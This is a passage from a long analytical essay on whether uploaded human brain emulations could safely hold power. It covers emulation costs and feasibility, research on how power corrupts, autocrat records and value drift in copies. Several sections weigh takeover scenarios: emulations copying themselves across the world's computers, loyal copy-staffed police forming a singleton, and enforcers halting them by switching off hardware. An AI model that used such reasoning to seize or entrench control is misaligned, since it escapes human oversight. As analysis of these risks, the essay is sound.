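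Hanson argues that ordinary means could achieve most of the gains Shulman expects from cooperation, and more easily. Farmers who couldn't grow enough on their own land have long faced starvation, yet property, contracts and trade still let farmers live alongside one another. Emulations could do better, because an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made. The copy might start with certain resources and accept that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. This requires some selection for people who will keep such a bargain peacefully, but much less than producing total devotion to a group would. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

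A commenter on the post added that it matters which values the members share. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they all agree but still won't die for one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a loyal force by copying an ordinary person. An ordinary person's values are partly indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them, so each copy of someone who wants to survive would want its own survival.

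Hanson is more convincing than Shulman about what a market would produce. Shulman's evidence that superorganisms would win is mostly a list of their advantages, and he says little about what they would lose by giving up variety. But the proposal could work even if superorganisms lost in the market, because it only needs a police force that stays loyal for long enough, and a government can afford to run an inefficient one. Hanson's alternative also depends on somebody to enforce the contracts. If copies of one person staffed the courts and the police, ordinary trade could continue under a singleton.

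### What researchers can do now

When Shulman wrote in 2010, the latest technical roadmap suggested that human emulation might be feasible by the middle of the century. Schons gives a similar date in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years and that costs could be ten times higher.

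Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine measurements from many brains to get enough data, so the result won't have any one person's memories or personality. A generic emulation would be a great scientific achievement, but it would be useless for the proposal, which relies on knowing who the person was. Emulations of specific people would therefore come later than the late 2040s, and nobody has estimated how much later.

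The main difficulty is a shortage of data about what neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best attempt so far, according to Schons, captured about half the neurons of an immobilised roundworm for a few minutes. A wiring diagram alone can't supply this data, because very different settings for the neurons and their connections can produce similar activity. For large brains, researchers will have to infer what the neurons do from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons calls speculative.

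News about flies has made brain emulation look more advanced than it is. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how researchers turn the underlying map of 139,255 neurons into a working model. The map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how they respond to signals, so researchers at Berkeley gave every neuron in their 2024 model the same firing threshold and guessed the strength of each connection from the number of contacts. The model's predictions about how a fly responds to sugar were partly right when the researchers tested them on living flies.

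In September 2026, a larger map appeared, covering the whole central nervous system of a male fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to the video game Doom and then to other games. In the Doom demonstration, the developers chose which cells would fire the gun. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined several of these projects and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't cover the whole path from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

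Human-scale simulations have advanced mainly in size. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that the model ran at 1/120 of human speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. In September, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set how strongly each small region connects to the others, but their program picks the individual connections at random. Those connections never change, so the model can't learn.

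Because its connections are random, CerebroSim can regenerate each one from a seed number when needed instead of storing them all. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the baseline. Regenerating connections wouldn't work for an emulation of a person, because a person's connections result from a particular life and no short formula will reproduce them. The builders would have to store them, and storage accounts for most of the cost.

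### The price of one emulation

The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, almost entirely because of the memory required. Storing the state of every connection in one brain takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The detailed calculations were done with the help of an AI model, and the memo calls them rough.

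Even these figures assume that some shortcuts work. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so the memo's author assumes the software updates a connection only when a signal arrives. Updating every connection at every step would take between 400,000 and a million chips. Feng and colleagues used a similar shortcut at human scale, but with simpler neurons and connections that never change. The memo's author calls the overhead of passing signals between so many chips the biggest unknown. The low figure also assumes that the builders can remove a large share of the weakest connections without harm, so the cheapest emulation of a carefully chosen person would lack many of that person's connections.

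Other estimates are close. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw computing power. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 20,000 chips even with the simplest model neurons, and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schons co-wrote the 2025 report and the memo takes its baseline from it.

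The limit of about five times human speed exists because the chips must stay synchronized. After each 100 microseconds of simulated brain time, every chip waits for the others to finish. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. At five times human speed, it can take only 20, and the calculations need about 11. At ten times human speed, it could take only 10, which is too short for the calculations. More chips would shorten the calculations, at a higher price, but at a hundred times human speed each step could take only one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return.

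Salamon's four-year lead would give emulations four thousand years of thinking at a thousand times human speed, but only twenty years at five times human speed. Even the lower speed is optimistic by present standards, because it is 600 times as fast as the Fudan simulation, and the emulations would use more detailed neurons.

### A hundred emulations for two years

Suppose a government gives the first batch enough hardware to run 100 emulations at once, day and night, and wants ten years of thought from each. At five times human speed, that takes two years.

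| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per emulation | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Rent per emulation per hour | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Chips for 100 emulations | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Rent for 100 emulations per year | $17.5 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |
| Rent for ten years of thought each | $35 billion | $70 billion | $140 billion |

The last row multiplies the yearly rent by two, which is correct only if the hourly price covers running at top speed. At the central estimate it does, because the price is rent on the chips, and an emulation needs that many chips to hold its memory however fast it runs. At the low estimate, the emulation can't quite reach top speed. With half as many chips, each has to calculate twice as many neurons, and a step takes at least 22 microseconds. Even without counting the time the chips need to exchange signals,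 this limits the emulation to about four and a half times human speed, so ten years of thought would take more than two years and cost somewhat more than $35 billion. At the high estimate, there is some time to spare in each step.

At the central price, an hour of one emulation's thought costs $8,000 at top speed and $40,000 at ordinary speed. The memo's author compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior professional, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive. The hundred emulations would produce 8.76 million hours of thought over the two years, for which professionals would charge about $1.75 billion. A government would pay the difference only for something it couldn't get by hiring people, such as ten unbroken years of one person's thought within two years.

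These sums leave out the cost of scanning, which would affect who is in the first batch. Schons estimates that, at current equipment prices, the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. If a later scan costs $20 billion, adding a new person costs as much as running an existing emulation for 57 years. At the memo's figure of $4 billion for an optimised scan, the equivalent is 11 years. Anyone on a budget will be tempted to scan two or three people and copy them, which would leave a group of 100 with only two or three points of view.

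### What this does to a sudden takeover

Given the computing requirements above, the most frightening scenario, in which one emulation copies itself across the world's computers and takes control within a week, could not happen. The memo uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026. A hundred emulations would need between 2.5% and 10% of them, and the owners would notice. Even using all of them, only about 2,000 emulations could run.

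Shulman's police force would need far more chips. One officer for each resident of a city of a million people would require 20 billion at the central estimate, 500 times the world's supply. A lineage of emulations couldn't undercut human workers either, so the competition that is supposed to produce superorganisms wouldn't begin. A thief who stole an emulation's saved state, a file of several petabytes, wouldn't have the hardware to run it.

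A hundred emulations would still be useful. If they ran at five times human speed, and using fresh copies removed the need for sleep, they would do as much work in a year as about 2,200 people with ordinary jobs. That much work wouldn't be enough by itself to take over the world, so the early danger from a small group of emulations comes mostly from what they might design with it, such as a more capable AI.

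Making an emulation would also be hard to hide. By the memo's estimate, scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers to build them and process the tissue. That is about the size of one large factory. A state could run such a factory in secret more easily than a start-up could, but it would still have to buy the cameras and lasers from suppliers.

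### If the costs fell

Prices in 2026 are a poor guide to a technology that may arrive in the 2040s. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before emulations could compete with well-paid professionals. Cheaper hardware could provide some of that reduction, and software that needs less hardware could provide more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, with no consensus. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10<sup>15</sup>, a figure from a 2020 survey by Joe Carlsmith, as enough to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. The emulations in the memo need 300 to 1,000 times as much.

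If somebody closes the whole gap and the price falls a thousandfold, an emulation costs $40 an hour, and the government with $35 billion a year can run 100,000 of them. At top speed, an hour of thought costs $8, which is less than most professionals charge in rich countries. Shulman's argument starts to work at about this price. Owners have a reason to make more copies, wages fall, and a rich state could afford a uniform police force.

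But Carlsmith's figure is for matching what a brain can do, and the proposal needs a particular person. Faster calculation alone wouldn't reduce the number of chips much, because the chips are needed to hold the connections. The builders would have to shrink the emulation, perhaps by training a smaller network to behave as it does. The memo's guess is that this could capture the next few seconds of somebody's behaviour with fairly little computing power. It expresses much less confidence about capturing how their beliefs would develop over months or years, which is what the first batch's supporters care about in a ruler. The smaller network would also be an imitation trained on behaviour, like the one in Wyeth's scheme, and might not think as the person did.

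Cheap hardware could make a takeover more sudden. If the first emulation arrives after companies have spent decades building enormous numbers of chips for other purposes, someone with access to them could start thousands or millions of copies on the first day. If chips are still scarce, the number of copies will grow slowly and everyone will have time to react. Delay therefore gives people longer to prepare but makes a slow start less likely.

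AI is the most likely cause of a large fall in cost, and if the memo is right, human-level AI will come before the first emulation. Most of the remaining delay would then come from laboratory work that AI can't speed up much. Growing neurons in dishes and learning their rules would take three to twelve months, and testing the method on mice and scanning a human would take two to four months each. The memo's summary allows for several years in all.

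By then, AI systems would have most of the advantages Shulman describes. Anyone with an AI's file can copy it, restart it from a saved version and staff an office with identical workers. By the memo's calculation, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Whoever controlled the AI would therefore have a uniform workforce, and perhaps a uniform army, before the first emulation ran. If nobody controlled the AI, the emulations would arrive too late to help.

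Supporters of the proposal often assume a halt to AI development, which would remove this competitor. The halt would have to last for years, and somebody would have to enforce it by monitoring the large data centres and deciding what runs on them. A hundred emulations would need millions of the same chips that AI uses, so the first batch could gain power only with the enforcer's permission. The enforcer could withdraw that permission at any time by switching off the machines.

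## Whether power would corrupt the people chosen

If the first batch gets secure machines, so that nobody outside the group can switch its members off, everyone else has to hope that they stay as decent as they were on the day of the scan. The usual reason for doubting this is Lord Acton's line from an 1887 letter, which Edge's *Power Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely* takes as its title. People use the line to make at least four different claims, and choosing the first batch carefully would do a lot to address some of these worries and little to address others.

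| Claim | What it predicts for a kind candidate | What careful selection could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes character | She becomes worse after taking power | Help only if some people are less susceptible and tests can find them |
| Power reveals character | She stays kind, if she really was kind | Solve most of the problem, if the tests reach the traits that power brings out |
| Bad people seek power | Nothing, if other people picked her | Solve the problem, by picking people who never sought the job |
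| Staying in power demands bad acts | She does things she would once have refused to do, or loses her place to somebody who will do them | Very little |

All four can be true of one ruler. They are hard to tell apart using the historical record, because most people who have ruled a country wanted to rule it, beat their rivals and then had to work to keep power.

The claim that bad people seek power is the easiest for supporters of the proposal to answer. They can turn away anyone who campaigns for a place, though they can't insist on complete reluctance, since a candidate has to agree to a scan that destroys her brain. This has some support from psychology. In Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, the psychologist Melissa Williams lists four kinds of trait that affect whether leaders behave ethically: desire for power, personality, individualism and values.

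However, the claim may explain less than people think. *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf, 2016) discusses evidence from the psychologist Dacher Keltner that considerate people are more likely than megalomaniacs and sociopaths to gain power in a variety of settings. Dorf thinks this makes sense, because people in a healthy institution prefer to give power to someone who will use it for the common good. Supporters want to choose the first batch in roughly the same way. But if groups already tend to promote considerate people, and powerful people still often behave badly, choosing considerate people isn't enough.

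### Giving power to people at random

Experimenters can set aside the question of who seeks power by assigning it at random. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment on what power does to people, which David Kipnis ran in 1972. Kipnis had 28 business students remotely supervise workers on a simulated task. He gave half of the students powers such as raising or cutting a worker's pay, while the other half could only use persuasion. The supervisors with powers relied on persuasion in only 32 (16%) of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also thought less of the workers. Only 35% wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers, and they were more likely to attribute a worker's effort to something external, such as pay.

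The 16% figure is weaker evidence of corruption than it seems, because a manager isn't corrupt for offering a raise just after the experimenter has told him he can. The managers' low opinion of the workers is more worrying. A supervisor who controls people's pay can't tell whether they would have worked hard without that control, and may conclude that they wouldn't have.

MacLellan asked a group of experts about replications of Kipnis's experiment, and none of them knew of a published one, so he ran a pilot. His participants made 28 attempts at leadership and hardly ever used formal powers, whether or not he had given them any. He also saw no clear difference in how they rated their workers. The pilot is far too small to refute Kipnis's experiment, which was also small.

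*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used real money and many more people. In the first study, 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader divided points, which were worth money, with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 and leave the follower with 60 less. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which made their followers lose 180 in total.

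The researchers counted a choice as corrupt if it enriched the leader but reduced the total payout. With one follower and three options, the estimated chance of a corrupt choice was 39%. It rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

Some of this increase may have little to do with power itself. When a leader with three followers took the extra 50 points, each follower lost only 20. The fourth option also tripled what a selfish leader could gain. But this hardly matters for the proposal, because the members of a singleton would also have far more to gain and far more people to spread the losses over.

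In the second study, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do, before anyone knew who would lead. About 97% rejected the selfish option. The researchers announced this result and then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each, in three stages. At the second stage, 72 of the leaders got more followers, and at the third they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low kept to their own standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

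Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from corruption as their power grew. A study of this size could have missed a modest protective effect, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by picking honest people. Power corrupted leaders with low testosterone too, but its effect was more than twice as strong in those with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suspect that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, links power to corruption, and that testosterone makes people more prone to this narcissism. An emulation would have no glands, so its builders would have to decide how much testosterone to simulate.

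### Evidence that power brings out what is already there

Other research is more favorable to the proposal. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) looked at moral identity, roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions, and people with a weak one less alert.

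MacLellan describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Students who tended to see relationships as exchanges left more of the work to their partners, while students who tended to feel responsible for others took on more of it themselves. Researchers writing on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology report two experiments in which they first led people to think well or badly of cheating. Power then increased cheating among people who had been led to think well of it and reduced it among those who had been led to think badly of it.

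These results don't directly contradict the Swiss ones, since honesty and moral identity are different traits. But DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people real control over other people's money. The proposal would also give people real control, so the Swiss result probably deserves more weight.

The largest summary of this research is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), in which Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined 813 samples with 269,534 participants. They found that power is associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less inhibited behaviour, and that it affects behaviour mainly through people's feelings. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey says power is associated with helping others and speaking up as well as with aggression and sexual harassment,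 and advises companies to select or train people well before promoting them. The advice is sensible but goes further than these averages, which don't show that the people who helped had better characters beforehand than the people who harassed others.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is a smaller summary, covering 106 results from 14,871 people. Experimenters made some of these people feel powerful for a while, which overall had no significant effect on how much they helped, gave or cooperated. But feeling powerful made people more generous by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see their behaviour, and less generous by 0.37 when nobody could, though the second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 23 of the 106 results come with information about visibility, so the exact figures may not hold up. If the pattern is real, it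 is a problem for the proposal, because candidates will know they are being watched during the selection, but a singleton's members may have nobody above them. Their machines could record everything they do, but this would help only if somebody outside the group could act on the recordings.

One finding favours the narrower versions of the proposal. The psychology paper *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the bad effects only to power over others. If this is right, the risk of corruption comes from putting emulations in charge of everyone else, not from giving them secure machines of their own. Uploaded safety researchers who owned their hardware but governed nobody would have control over their own lives without much power over others.

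### Why a candidate's sincerity is weak evidence

Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation for why decent people might change once they gain power. It implies that nobody, including the candidate, would foresee the change.

Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But he would have had trouble gaining power if he had announced this plan, and people aren't perfect liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured young men who sincerely believed that the current chiefs were corrupt and that the tribe needed somebody better. Once in charge, such a man enjoys power and tries to keep it. He feels that he has earned some reward for his work, and that his children deserve help more than other people's children do. He may still believe that he holds power for the good of the tribe.

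If an interviewer asked this man about his plans beforehand, he would answer honestly, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal that power would corrupt him. A faithful brain scan would copy his tendency to be corrupted along with everything else. An AI would have no particular reason to share that tendency unless it learned it from human writing.

Yudkowsky accepts that people may call this a just-so story, and that he would have to restate it for real hunter-gatherer bands, which tend to stop any one man from getting far above the others. Commenters raised further objections. Stalin might have agreed before he had any power that communism justified sending opponents to labour camps, in which case he acted on bad ideals he already held. Kings who inherit a throne often leave ruling to their officials, which suggests that a hunger for power over millions is more common in people who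 fought for it than in people who didn't. If that is right, a first batch of people who never sought power would be safer than most rulers.

Yudkowsky thinks that people can beat the temptation. While writing about a journalist who had treated him unfairly, he realised that he could present only his own side and nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to go away, and he says he recognised it at once as the temptation of power. But he doesn't conclude that people who have resisted the temptation should rule. He admires George Washington for refusing a crown, and he thinks that anyone who beats the temptation should look for ways to avoid seizing power. He admits that seizing it might in theory be somebody's only ethical choice, though he would need a lot of convincing.

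Supporters of the proposal believe that humanity could soon be in that position. A commenter argued that if power corrupts everybody, people who know this may as well take it themselves, since they would probably be slightly better than whoever else got it. The commenter also noted the obvious reply, that it is sometimes possible to stop anyone from having the power.

### What autocrats have done

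The experiments were short and the stakes were small. The leaders in the second Swiss study earned about $59 on average. They were about 21 years old and studied business, which may matter because business and economics students cooperated less than nurses did in an experiment MacLellan cites. A sixty-year-old chosen for kindness might do better. But leaders in a laboratory don't hold power long enough to attract flatterers or make enemies. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but would also let them take more for themselves.

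Rulers have held real power for decades, although it wasn't assigned to them at random. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, comparing economic growth under each autocrat with the average across all countries and years. By chance alone, 2.5% of autocrats would have had growth clearly above the average, and another 2.5% clearly below it. The study found that 3.3% were clearly above, which is close enough to 2.5% to be luck, and 6.8% were clearly below, which is too many to be luck.

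Even the successful autocrats may deserve little credit for their countries' growth. Rizio and Skali found that growth in the five or ten years after one took over was no different from growth before. When an economically bad autocrat took over, growth fell.

Economic growth is a poor measure of whether a ruler is good, since a government can build factories and torture people at the same time. Growth also varies so much from year to year that most autocrats will look average whatever they do. The result is still discouraging, because Rizio and Skali can't distinguish a benevolent autocrat from a selfish one who happened to benefit from growth, so they argue that their count is more likely to exaggerate benevolence than to understate it.

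According to some theories, an autocrat might govern well for selfish reasons. If he owns a large part of the economy, he gets richer when it grows. If he depends on a small elite that is secure enough to remove him, he has to govern well to stay in power. Without such incentives, rulers have often behaved like Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who gathered a fortune of about $5 billion while his country became much poorer.

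More recent work suggests that restraints inside a government matter a great deal. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies with working institutions, such as a strong ruling party, from personalist ones, in which one person or a small elite holds the power. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years. Across many measures of autocracy and personal rule, whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist regimes accounted for the difference.

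Blattman and colleagues suggest that a ruler with few supporters can reward them directly and neglect schools and roads, that investors fear he will take their property, and that advisers tell him what he wants to hear. Such regimes also have more conflict. A first group of a few dozen uploaded people would be a small elite of this kind, however well-meaning they were, unless they had rules that could stop any one of them.

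Past autocrats are an unfair sample because most of them, like Stalin, fought for power. Dearnaley partly acknowledges this when he calls the sample possibly biased. But their record is better evidence of how decisions suffer when nobody can safely contradict the ruler, a problem that would affect a kind ruler too.

### How an emulation's position would differ

An emulated ruler would lack several of the pressures that have made autocrats behave badly, but also several that have made them behave well.

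Emulations don't die of old age, so an emulated ruler who expected to stay in power for a thousand years could be patient, with less reason to grab what he can than a ruler who expects to lose power soon. He also wouldn't need an heir. A commenter on Yudkowsky's account pointed out that the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, remembered as wise and able, probably undid much of his own good work by leaving the empire to his son Commodus. But death has also ended many bad governments. Francisco Franco could still be ruling Spain if he had been emulated. Instead he died in 1975, and Rizio and Skali show the country rising from −7 to +10 by 1982 on a standard scale of democracy that runs from −10 to +10.

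Emulated rulers might not need other people's labour either. An autocrat whose income depends on his subjects has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. If machines did all the work, he would lose that reason, though he would also gain nothing by exploiting people. This change would come slowly, because at the prices in the 2026 memo the first emulations would cost far more than human workers. They would also rely on people to build their chips and run their power stations. They might therefore behave well for years while they needed those people, and the rest of humanity could learn little from this about how they would behave afterwards.

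The advisers could be copies of the ruler. A copy may have less reason to flatter a ruler who shares its aims, and the ruler may be more willing to listen to it. But a copy is likely to miss whatever the ruler has missed and to find the same excuses convincing. Suppose each member of a group of ten has a 20% chance of becoming corrupt. If they are different people and their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one becomes corrupt, but less than a 1% chance that a majority does. If they are ten copies of one person in the same situation, the chance that they all become corrupt could be close to 20%. Different people would also be in the same situation as each other, so their real chance of a corrupt majority would lie somewhere between 1% and 20%.

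Finally, nobody could credibly threaten to revolt. This is the best reply to the claim that staying in power requires bad acts. Dictators kill rivals and bribe generals partly because they are afraid, and a ruler with a perfectly loyal police force and no rivals would have much less to fear. However, the first batch would have to become secure before this applied, perhaps by disarming governments against their will, and its members might do things in that period that made it dangerous for them to give up power later. They would also still have each other as rivals. And according to theories Rizio and Skali review, the threat of revolt makes some autocrats govern well, so removing it would remove that pressure.

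### Whether luxury would be enough

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley firmly rejects the idea that virtual dictators would be harmless. He imagines someone arguing that they would be, because an emulation's food, palaces and servants could all be virtual and would take few resources to provide. A ruler with nothing to fear might also have no wish to bother anyone.

Dearnaley agrees that dictators would want palaces, but says people also want security, the admiration of their near-equals, the adoration of crowds, and the power to make others do things their way. They also want nice things for their relatives, some of whom would still be biological and need real houses. Many of these wishes involve imposing on other people. Dearnaley adds that dictators don't retire once they have a good enough palace, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. He has sometimes wondered whether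 the world would be better with a comfortable witness protection programme for dictators who were ready to step down.

Some historical evidence supports his view. Another commenter on the evolutionary account observed that Hitler and Stalin were not very self-indulgent, considering what they could have had. They seemed to use their power to get more power and to hurt people they regarded as enemies. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's story, which would suggest harems and feasts, and a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to buy off a ruler with luxury.

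Still, Dearnaley's argument is strongest against the kind of person who becomes a dictator today. Many people have enough money to live well and don't try to run their neighbours' lives, although it is hard to know how many would try if it were easy. A first batch that had made few enemies could also retire more safely than a dictator can, though its members might not want to.

His remark that even a very moral person might turn into a micromanaging autocrat is more relevant to people chosen for their virtue. A ruler who sincerely believes that gambling ruins lives could quickly abolish it everywhere, and might then consider banning alcohol. Because she would be sincere and take nothing for herself, tests for greed or dishonesty wouldn't identify her, and a strong moral identity could make her more controlling.

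### Selfishness as a considered conclusion

Even this ruler is trying to help. But the people chosen could turn against everyone else's interests without being corrupted by power if, as Dai worries, selfish values are correct, or reflection leads people to them even if they aren't.

Dai mentions this only in passing, but it might happen as follows. A kind woman wakes up as an emulation and spends a subjective century asking why she helps strangers. She decides that some of her generosity came from wanting approval, and some from an instinct for fairness that was useful among people who could retaliate. Now that nobody can reward or punish her, she can't find a convincing argument for caring about a stranger's pain, though she needs none to care about her own. Eventually she concludes that caring about strangers was a lifelong mistake. Nobody has flattered or bribed her, and she would pass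 an honesty test as easily as before.

She could have reasoned better. If an evolutionary explanation discredits her sense of fairness, it should also discredit her selfishness, which natural selection explains at least as well. Being an emulation also makes selfishness harder to define. If a thousand copies of her are running, she has to decide whether "my interests" means the interests of one copy or of all of them. Once she cares about other copies, she may see less reason to exclude other people. But she may equally well care only about her copies, which would not help the rest of humanity.

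Wyeth doesn't believe in correct values, so on his view a person who reflects on her values has no fact about selfishness to discover. If she cares about others when she starts, she can go on caring. This resolves the worry that selfishness is correct, but not the worry that reflection tends to make people selfish. Whether it does depends on how human minds behave when they have a great deal of time and nobody to answer to, which no experiment has come close to testing.

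A better reply is that a selfish ruler might still leave plenty for everyone else. Wyeth says that most of his own preferences have diminishing returns, so each addition matters less to him than the one before. A ruler like that would soon run out of selfish uses for a galaxy. If she had even a slight preference for other people's happiness, she could give them a hundred million stars out of a hundred billion and hardly notice, since she would still have 99.9% of them.

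The Swiss experiment is less reassuring. When a leader with three followers took the most selfish option, the total fell from 310 points to 280, a loss of about 10%, which would be acceptable to someone who can tolerate losing 10 or 20% of the future's potential. But the followers' combined share fell from 210 points to 30. A seventh of a fair share of a galaxy would still make everyone extremely rich, provided that the ruler only wanted to have more than they did. It would be worth very little if she also wanted them to obey her, because no amount of spare wealth would satisfy that wish. The people choosing the first batch should therefore worry more about candidates who need to get their way than about candidates who like money.

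## Whether the emulations would keep the values they were chosen for

Even if power never tempts the first people uploaded, they could still come to want things they would once have rejected. The software might copy them imperfectly, or a very long life might change them. They might also alter themselves to become smarter or to keep up with a rival who had done so.

### Errors in the copy

No emulation will behave exactly as the original brain would have, because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow (Yudkowsky 2016, *Faithful simulation*). Most of these differences matter no more than the different thoughts someone would have had on Tuesday after a worse night's sleep. But the builders have to rule out the differences that do matter. In Yudkowsky's example, a small, consistent error in how the software models serotonin, a brain chemical that affects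 mood, turns a decent person into a psychopath.

Checking each part of the model separately might miss a small error that all the parts share. Suppose each of the brain's 170 trillion connections is modeled as either 1% too strong or 1% too weak. If the errors are random, they nearly cancel out, and the average strength is wrong by about one part in a billion. If they all go in the same direction, the average is wrong by 1%, though no single connection looks any worse.

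Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a comment that the builders should judge the whole model by its behaviour. The model would pass if a second system, as capable as the one that built it, could not easily distinguish it from the real brain. He thought a powerful system could probably learn to spot the differences that matter, but expected Yudkowsky to consider this far too hard to rely on. The test is also difficult because a destructive scan leaves no living brain for comparison. The builders could check the emulation against records of what the person did, but not against what the person would have done over the next ten years.

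The errors most likely to go undetected are those whose effects appear slowly. The 2026 memo notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's fast signalling is robust. Learning and mood are much easier to disrupt. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with faulty rules for learning could therefore do well in an interview on its first day and be a noticeably different person a year later. These rules are hard to measure because the methods detailed enough to show individual connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to track a connection over several days.

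The builders also need to know what the neurons are made of. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* bets that neurons have at least dozens of importantly different kinds of membrane protein, and that a scan would have to measure the amount of each one throughout every cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung hypothesizes that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell and that cells of one type behave in roughly the same way, which would make the task easier. But using typical values for each type would replace some of the person's own chemistry with an average, and the builders would have chosen this person for being unusual.

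### Long lives and little company

Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that could change anyone. For an emulation running at five times human speed, an hour's conversation with a biological friend would last five hours. At a thousand times human speed, it would wait almost 17 hours for a friend who took a minute to answer. The emulation could slow down to talk, but it would lose some of the extra thinking time it was made to provide.

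Other emulations running at the same speed would be better company. Our ancestors lived in small bands, so a few dozen people may be enough. Each companion would need another 20,000 chips at the memo's central estimate. But if a hundred emulations spend ten years mostly with each other while two years pass outside, they may come to share assumptions that no outsider has had a chance to question.

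Nobody knows how a human mind would change over 200 years of continuous experience. Hanson, describing his book on the MIT IDE website, guesses that an emulation that keeps running would stay useful for perhaps a subjective century. That century would pass in twenty years at five times human speed, or in about five weeks at a thousand times. If he is right, an emulated ruler who was patient because he expected to govern for a thousand years would need replacing long before then, perhaps with a younger version of himself.

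### Making an emulation smarter

Supporters may want the first batch to be smarter than any human, to solve problems no one else has solved or to keep up with AI. One method is to alter many copies at random, pick the best problem-solver, and repeat the process with copies of it. This requires very little understanding of the brain. Hanson doubts that this would achieve much, because random changes to a brain usually do damage. But some people function well after surgeons have removed half of their brain, so brains can survive some very large changes.

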